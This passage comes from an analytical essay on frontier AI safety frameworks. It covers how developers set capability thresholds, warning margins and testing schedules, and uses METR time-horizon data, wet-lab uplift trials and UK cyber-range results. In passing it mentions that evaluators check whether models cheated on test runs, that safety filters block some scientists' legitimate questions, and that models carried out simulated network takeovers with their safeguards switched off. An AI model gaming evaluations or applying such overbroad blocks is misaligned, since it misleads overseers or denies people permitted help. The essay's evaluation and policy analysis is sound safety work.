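Only four people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five without. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the results and estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

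Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to measure the main outcome precisely. If the models had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate between about 1 and 13 percent, so even if the tasks had matched Karnofsky's scenario exactly, the result could not have shown whether the rate was above or below his 10 percent.

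The participants' tasks were harder than Karnofsky's scenario in some ways and easier in others. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas Karnofsky's novice has six months. But the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. They may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

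*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, often close to or above that of experts. The models gave no clear advantage on a long virology exercise, perhaps because all participants had received the key research paper. Whether a model meets a threshold of "significant help" for novices could therefore depend on whether the developer tests people on a computer or in a laboratory.

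Estimating the harm that could follow from laboratory success requires a further forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected an outbreak caused by people to be only twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as successful. Their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the actual results and one another's answers. This suggests that people can come to agree about how dangerous a capability is, although seeing other people's forecasts can produce agreement without new evidence.

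### Between low and high risk

By February 2026, Anthropic described its position on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive wet-lab trial but considered the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. It didn't name the trial, but it may well have been the one by Hong and colleagues, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped to fund.

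Better trials would narrow this zone, but they are slow. The wet-lab study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The study's co-author proposes in the article for METR that researchers run such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still reliable. The public would face some extra risk between trials. The co-author considers that tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

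A rule-out standard will produce false alarms. If the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards was probably a false alarm, at least for the threat the trial examined. Some of the harm falls on scientists whose legitimate questions the filters block. But early use also lets developers find and fix errors in their filters before a more dangerous model arrives. Anthropic says that complying with the ASL-3 standard led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers.

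False alarms also undermine the compromise between people with different timelines. In the earlier example, the sceptic B would tolerate a false alarm rate of up to about 37 percent. Once every new model passes the quick tests, the rule-out standard triggers the safeguard every time. B then always pays for both the tests and the safeguard, which is worse than building the safeguard immediately, the policy B refused at the start. B would accept these terms only if the models' progress had raised B's estimate above 11 percent.

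A company can accept false alarms for its own models, but it can't make its competitors accept them. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case for industry-wide action. Evidence that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon would alarm almost anyone, while an admission that nobody can rule this out will mainly persuade people who already think developers should bear the burden of proof.

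### A threshold for automated AI research

Defining a danger level is even harder when the harm would come from later models. Karnofsky describes a possible feedback loop if AI could do the work of a leading company's researchers. A team of a few hundred people might gain the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more, and progress could become far faster than it is today. This could lead to new weapons, AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, or a sudden shift in the balance of power. He calls some of these risks speculative and highly debatable, so setting a danger level for AI research requires forecasting what the automated researchers would build.

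Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Once a model could automate entry-level research, the company would have to protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 standard and explain in an affirmative case how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as an observed or projected increase in effective compute of roughly 1,000 times in a single year. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35 times a year, so the threshold equals roughly two years of such progress (35 × 35) in one.

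The last factor was an informal estimate, so the result is less precise than it looks. If improvements after training had contributed a factor of 2 instead of 3, a modest difference, growth would have been about 24 times a year and the threshold would have changed by a factor of two, to about 550.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with one. Williams and Freund explain that the new threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic had already used this measure for the second of the old thresholds. A model that automated entry-level research without doubling the pace of progress would therefore have crossed a threshold under the old policy but not under the new one. Anthropic also dropped its promise to produce an affirmative case. It now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument"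 about the risks at this level, but commits itself only to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

One reason to prefer the new definition is that nobody had shown that automating a junior researcher's job would be dangerous. Another is that the pace of AI progress is more closely connected to the harms Karnofsky describes. But a developer can test a model on a junior researcher's tasks before relying on it, whereas it can confirm a year of doubled progress only when the year is over. To act earlier, it has to predict how much the model will speed up research, which makes a forecast of the rate of progress part of the rule's "if" condition.

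Anthropic had changed its mind about a danger level before. Its original policy treated an early ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further tests instead. A company may make such changes because it has learned more about the risk, or because it wants to avoid the consequences of its own rule. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself saw that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

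### How specific the published thresholds are

Most other companies have defined their thresholds less precisely than Anthropic or OpenAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere's framework to 34 percent for version 2.2 of Anthropic's.

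Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative capability thresholds. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI scored higher because it set a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement.

The companies also paid little attention to outside conditions that affect how much capability is dangerous. Ten of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on monitoring changes such as the growing abilities of attackers or the falling cost of getting dangerous help from a model. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind the highest mark, 50 percent, for considering information beyond its models' test results. No company fully justified its claim that the safeguards paired with each threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

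These grades measure what companies wrote, not whether their thresholds are set at the right level. A company could earn a good mark for a clear threshold that was far too high. Anthropic's calculation for AI research also shows that a number can be exact without being well founded. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, since the older industries developed their practices over decades.

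The missing numbers matter most for risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and its probability. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. To apply such a limit, a company would have to estimate how likely each capability was to cause the harm. More exact thresholds would therefore require companies to make more of their forecasts explicit, and outsiders could then challenge those forecasts.

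Vague wording lets people with very different forecasts sign the same rule. Someone who fears even slight help to a terrorist can agree that "meaningful uplift" is dangerous, and so can someone who would worry only about complete working instructions. But this postpones their disagreement until a model comes close to the threshold, when the developer has the most to lose from a strict interpretation. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

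## How much warning a trigger must give

A developer that has chosen a danger level still has to decide how far below it to set the trigger. If the trigger is too close, a model may reach the danger level before the safeguard is ready. If it is too far below, the developer may pay for a safeguard years before anyone needs it. The right distance depends on how fast capability grows, how often the developer tests, and how long the safeguard takes to build.

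### The warning condition

AI capability has tended to grow by multiples, so doublings are a convenient unit. A model with an eight-hour time horizon is three doublings above one with a one-hour time horizon. The warning margin is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger level, and steady exponential growth adds the same number of doublings every month.

In the worst case, a test finds a model just below the trigger, so the developer does nothing. Its models keep improving until the next test, and they improve further while staff run that test and interpret the results. Only then does the developer decide to build the safeguard, and capability continues to grow until the work is finished. The trigger is early enough if:

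warning margin ≥ *g* × (test interval + time to get results + lead time) + largest jump + test error

Here *g* is the fastest plausible growth rate, in doublings per month. Multiplying it by the three periods gives the most capability could rise along a steady trend before the safeguard works. The largest jump is the furthest a new model could rise above that trend in that time. Test error is the most the first test could have understated the model's ability. If a model that seemed just below the trigger was really one doubling above it, the developer has lost one doubling of warning.

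The growth rate has to be the fastest plausible one because a trigger based on the average would be late whenever progress was faster than average. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The low end implies a doubling every seven and a half months, and the high end every four months. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered these forecasts much too conservative.

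Getting results can also take longer than running the test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to restart failed runs and check whether the model cheated. A laboratory trial with human novices can take more than a year. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, each year of delay multiplies the required margin by ten. This supports the warning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

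### Two forecasters and one danger level

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, a level invented for this example. The developer tests every three months, gets results after one month, and needs 24 months to build the safeguard. Assume for now that there are no jumps in capability or test errors. The trigger must then be set low enough to leave 28 months of growth before the model reaches the danger level.

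Forecaster C thinks time horizons could double every 3.6 months, the recent rate reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Forecaster D thinks they will double no faster than every seven months, the rate since 2019 reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Over 28 months, time horizons could therefore grow by a factor of about 220 (7.8 doublings) on C's view, but at most 16 (four doublings) on D's.

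| | C: doubling every 3.6 months | D: doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with a 24-month lead time | About 220 times | 16 times |
| Trigger | About 4.5 hours | About 62 hours |
| Margin with a 1-month lead time | About 2.6 times | About 1.6 times |
| Trigger | About 380 hours | About 610 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. With the 24-month lead time, C says the trigger has fired and the developer should already be building. D says it hasn't fired and expects it to do so in another eight or nine months. They accept the same danger level and test result but disagree about whether the rule applies today.

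With a lead time of one month, C and D agree that the trigger hasn't fired. They still want different triggers, but the difference matters little. If D accepts C's trigger of 380 hours, D expects the safeguard to be ready about five months too early, compared with 26 months if D accepts C's 4.5-hour trigger in the first case.

The forecasters' disagreement affects the decision only if the safeguard would take between about 15 and 32 months to build. At C's growth rate, models would go from 27 hours to 1,000 hours in about 19 months, and at D's rate in about 36 months. Testing takes four of those months, which leaves about 15 months or 32 months for building the safeguard. If it takes less time than that range, both forecasters think the developer can wait, and if it takes more, both think the developer should start now.

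A promise to pause can replace most of the margin. If the developer stops before its models reach the danger level and waits until the safeguard is ready, the trigger only has to cover the test interval and the time to get results. C would then set the trigger at about 460 hours and D at about 670. The drawback is that the pause could last up to 24 months, and competitors that have made no such promise would continue during it.

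Anthropic's first policy relied on a pause in this way. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes the policy's plan to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and to set triggers about sixfold below the capabilities of concern. Because effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, this left a margin of a factor of 1.5. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic later estimated, that margin lasts about six weeks. That was enough time to finish the tests, but Anthropic would have had to pause for any safeguard that took longer.

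### Errors in the test

Time horizons become harder to measure as models improve, because evaluators have few very long tasks. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was at the top of that range, it was 5.5 times the estimate.

Allowing for an error of that size would lower C's trigger from 4.5 hours to about 50 minutes, and D's from 62 hours to about 11. Both triggers would then be below 27 hours. C and D would agree that the developer should start building, because the test's possible error makes waiting too risky for both of them.

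Better tests therefore give developers more time. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A developer that based its allowance for error on these limits could raise its trigger by almost one doubling and wait more than three months longer at C's growth rate, or more than six at D's. However, METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

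An error that shifts every result by the same factor cancels out, as long as the developer sets the danger level on the same test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A change in doubling time matters more over longer periods. If C's doubling time were 10 percent shorter, the margin for 28 months would rise from 220 to about 400, while the margin for five months would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9.

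The scale can also change. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its test. On average, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. D's 16-fold margin would become about 28-fold, so anyone setting a trigger in hours has to specify the version of the test. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A small improvement could carry a model through that whole range, which makes it a bad place for a trigger.

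If the danger level refers to work outside the test, the choice of scale may matter more than the growth rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio of 33 also applies at a 50 percent success rate, and a model is dangerous only when it can do 1,000 hours of real research, C's trigger on the benchmark would rise to about 150 hours and D's to about 2,000, and neither would have fired. The ratio is larger than the 14-fold gap between C's and D's original triggers.

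### A limit on growth instead of a date

C and D only have to estimate the most that AI could improve during one 28-month period, not when it will reach 1,000 hours. People with very different timelines may be able to agree on that estimate.

The limit is still a forecast, because anyone who says that a correctly set trigger hasn't fired is predicting that no model will reach the danger level before the developer could detect it and finish the safeguard. This prediction sets only an earliest date for the capability, which might arrive soon after that date or never. Few people would dispute such a prediction over five months, but over several years it leads to much the same argument about timelines that the commitment was meant to avoid.

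Growth may also accelerate. A METR investigation discussed in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, probably in large part because AI was automating research. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times Anthropic's historical rate, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up work on their successors.

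Some of this acceleration may already be part of C's growth rate. But if the rate doubled again, to one doubling every 1.8 months, the trigger for a 24-month lead time would fall from 4.5 hours to about 75 seconds. With a one-month lead time, it would fall to about 146 hours, still well above the time horizons of public models. A developer that can build its safeguard quickly can therefore be badly wrong about growth and still have enough warning.

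Outsiders may find it hard to check a developer's assumption about growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up its competitors.

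### The cost of early triggers

An early trigger causes false alarms even if the test is perfect. The test may correctly measure a model's time horizon at 4.5 hours, but progress might stop before any model reaches the danger level of 1,000 hours. The further the trigger is below the danger level, the more likely a false alarm becomes.

Suppose one forecaster thinks progress has a 10 percent chance of stalling during each doubling, and a more sceptical one puts the chance at 40 percent. The table shows the probability each would give, once a trigger has fired, that models will eventually reach the danger level.

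| Trigger | Doublings to the danger level | 10 percent chance of a stall | 40 percent chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 hours | 1.4 | 86 percent | 49 percent |
| 62 hours | 4 | 66 percent | 13 percent |
| 4.5 hours | 7.8 | 44 percent | 2 percent |

With the costs in the earlier example, the safeguard is worth building if the danger is more than 10 percent likely to arrive. The first person would accept all three triggers, even though more than half of the alarms at 4.5 hours would be false. The sceptic would accept the triggers at 380 and 62 hours but reject the one at 4.5 hours, because 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

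The sceptic objects to the lowest trigger because they think dangerous AI probably won't arrive at all. A conditional rule was supposed to make that disagreement unimportant, and it does when the trigger is close to the danger level. But a long lead time requires a lower trigger, and people then have to decide again whether they believe in the danger.

False alarms may also make later alarms less effective. If a developer builds an expensive safeguard and still doesn't need it three years later, its managers may resist acting on the next trigger, or raise it. The developer could avoid some false alarms by setting its triggers higher, but it would then have to rely more on pausing.

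In the extreme case, the lead time is longer than any warning the tests could give. If a safeguard took ten years to build, even D would need a trigger at about 17 seconds. Models passed that point long ago, so the rule would require building to start immediately. The sceptic B rejected this policy in the earlier example, and writing it as an if-then commitment wouldn't make it any cheaper.

### When waiting has value

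Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and nobody can undo the development. Claude Henry published related work the same year. If people will learn more later, they have an extra reason to wait, because they can still develop the area then. Economists call this extra benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

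Suppose building on a valley is worth 10. Preserving it has a 30 percent chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, for an average of 9. If nobody will ever learn more, building is better. But suppose a survey next year will reveal what preserving the valley is worth, and a year's delay reduces the value of building to 9. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.3, because the owner can preserve the valley if that proves valuable and build if it doesn't.

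Similar reasoning applies to investments that a firm can't recover. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the environmental idea to Dixit and Pindyck's investment theory. A developer can't recover the money and staff time it spends on a specialised safeguard, which is a reason to wait before building it. But nobody can undo a catastrophe or recall published model weights, which is a reason to delay the model. A developer with an if-then commitment acts on both reasons, postponing the safeguard while models are weak and postponing the model if the safeguard is late.

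Waiting to build a safeguard has value only if the information can arrive in time to act on it. In the earlier example, A is better off building now if waiting has more than a 5 percent chance of making the safeguard too late, while the sceptic B can accept a much higher chance.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits part of the decision about safeguards, because tests can show how capable a model is even if nobody has started to build its safeguard. It fits a pause in AI development less well, since some information about dangerous capabilities comes only from building and testing stronger models. It also doesn't fit the lead time, because a developer may not find out how long a safeguard takes until it tries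 to build one. If a developer does no work on the safeguard before the trigger fires, the lead time it used to set the trigger may be little more than a guess.

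## Testing intervals and jumps between tests

A capability test measures what a model can do on the day of the test. Until the next test, the developer has to estimate how much its models' capabilities could have grown. Any testing schedule therefore depends on a forecast, even if the policy doesn't include one. A company that tests every six months is assuming that its models won't go from clearly safe to dangerous within six months.

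### What the testing rules assume

The first frontier safety frameworks scheduled tests mainly by effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). Three months later, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

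A testing schedule based on compute adjusts to some changes in the pace of AI development without anyone having to predict them. If a company scales up its training twice as fast, it has to test twice as often. But whoever writes the rule still has to predict how much capability a given increase in compute could add. For example, the small margin in Anthropic's first policy was enough only if effective compute was a good predictor of the capability in question.

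The table converts the three rules into months, using Anthropic's later estimate that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. It then shows how much time horizons would rise between tests at the two growth rates used earlier for forecasters C and D.

| Test at every | Months between tests | Rise in time horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Rise if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
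| Twofold increase | 2.3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Fourfold increase | 4.7 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Sixfold increase | 6.0 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

Compute is a poor measure of improvements that developers make after the main training run. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic first ran quick checks on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other such improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. The limit was previously three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

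Version 2.2 also measured effective compute by results. A fourfold increase meant that a model's scores had improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the older model with four times the compute. A jump in scores on these quick checks would therefore lead to a full round of tests, even if the company had spent little on training. A jump in an ability that the checks didn't cover could go unnoticed for up to six months. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

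The six-month limit shows how a schedule can go out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. Version 2.2 took effect during that period. At the new pace, models would improve as much in three months as they did in six when Anthropic wrote the rule.

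Newer frameworks rely less on fixed multiples of compute to schedule tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests when a new model or agent substantially advances the company's capability frontier. It combines automated tests, which OpenAI can run often, with slower studies by experts. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. It said it might test more often, or lower its alert thresholds, if progress made its safety buffer inadequate. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework instead calls for the company to publish risk reports every three to six months.

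These rules let companies respond to improvements that don't come from larger training runs, but also leave more to their judgement. An outsider could use the old multiples to estimate how much a model might improve before the next test, which isn't possible with terms like "regularly" and "substantially". Google DeepMind's wording explicitly bases the schedule on an estimate of how fast capability is growing.

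### How fast capability is growing

The best-known estimates of that growth come from METR, which introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. Forecaster D's doubling time of seven months is the average METR found for 2019 to 2025.

The average covers periods with different rates of growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks in January, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days. On the new tasks, two early versions of GPT-4 scored 35 and 57 percent lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55 percent higher, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thought the new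 tasks were better overall but acknowledged that they probably measured something slightly different.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase each year. The longest time horizon among public models had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours. Many of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

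Models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

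An early 2026 analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated growth at about ten times a year, up from three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. A developer that had lengthened its test interval because it expected a slowdown would have chosen too long an interval for 2026.

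Capability is also becoming harder to measure. To find a model's limit, evaluators need tasks that it fails, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. Some of these people fail, and ErnestScribbler found that taking their failed attempts into account would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, equivalent to one to two months of progress at the latest rate.

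Automatic scoring can also give models too much credit. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark. Such errors cause false alarms if the danger level depends on work that people would actually use. Errors that understate a model's abilities are more worrying for safety.

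### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A growth rate helps set a test interval only if capability grows fairly smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do not grow smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as three-digit addition, models did little better than chance as their training compute grew, then improved sharply beyond a certain size.

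In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden improvements came from how researchers scored the answers. Steady improvement can look sudden when a model gets no credit for partly correct answers. If a model has to get five digits right and gets each one right half the time, it will get the whole answer right only about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy on each digit, it will succeed 33 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it will succeed 77 percent of the time.

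When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by scoring them strictly enough. A jump in a score therefore need not come from a jump in the underlying skill. Even so, developers may not be able to predict every score in advance, and the underlying skill may not be all that matters.

Later research has had mixed success at making such predictions. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to accurately predict its success rate on a set of programming problems. OpenAI also reported a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on particular tasks to make abilities appear earlier, which in some cases let them predict whether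 an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This happens to match Anthropic's fourfold interval, but the method requires researchers to know which task to look at.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in 2025 and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple predictable trend only 39 percent of the time. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. Developers therefore have a weaker basis for forecasting one dangerous skill than for forecasting average performance.

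METR's results show the same contrast. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near 50 percent, but that average is a poor guide to whether it could do any particular task. If a dangerous activity resembled one of the tasks GPT-5 always failed, a slightly better model might do it reliably.

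The scale may also exaggerate some jumps. Fithian found little difference in difficulty among tasks in the two-to-30-minute range, so an analyst who saw a model's time horizon rise from two minutes to 30 might mistake a small improvement for a breakthrough.

Measurement error can make it impossible to tell whether a jump has happened. According to Cotra, the longest measured time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 hours when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That is about 1.3 doublings, compared with the 0.7 expected from a 3.6-month doubling time. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the model could have been slightly below the trend or three doublings above it.

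### The UK cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, provides the clearest recent case of a sudden change in test results. AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

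The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to a full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It also succeeded at 73 percent of separate expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes the later results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as so far above AISI's earlier trend that it became uncertain whether reliable forecasting was possible.

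AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

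The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

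If a developer had set its trigger at success on Zero Energy, the test would have given no warning, because one model never succeeded and another always did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing company Irregular, compares the same two models on tests with a range of scores.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | No successes | Success in every completed run |
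| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a complete attack. GPT-6 Astra did far better on both, but the improvement looks less abrupt than on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success on the hard tasks, and neither model could do the elite ones. The difficulty labels also didn't predict GPT-5.6 Sol's results well, since it did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

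Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps explain how both sets of results can be right. Suppose a 32-step attack fails if any step fails, and a model has the same chance of success at each step.

| Success rate for each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real models can retry some steps, so they won't follow these figures exactly. But a modest improvement in reliability can turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that usually works. Because the harm depends mainly on whether the whole attack works, a smooth rise in skill can lead to a sudden rise in danger.

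Developers can get more warning by measuring partial progress. AISI records how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. A developer could set a trigger at half the steps, or at 20 percent success on FrontierCyber's hard tasks. The developer would then have to predict how much further a model must improve before it can carry out a dangerous attack, and a single new model may improve that much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 percent on the hard tasks, so it wouldn't have reached the 20 percent trigger.

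### Why a test can understate what a model can do

Growth in capabilities between tests matters less if the last test was wrong. One common cause of error is weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance through methods such as better prompts, fine-tuning or a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps). Users who spend months with a model may find a better method than its evaluators found in a week.

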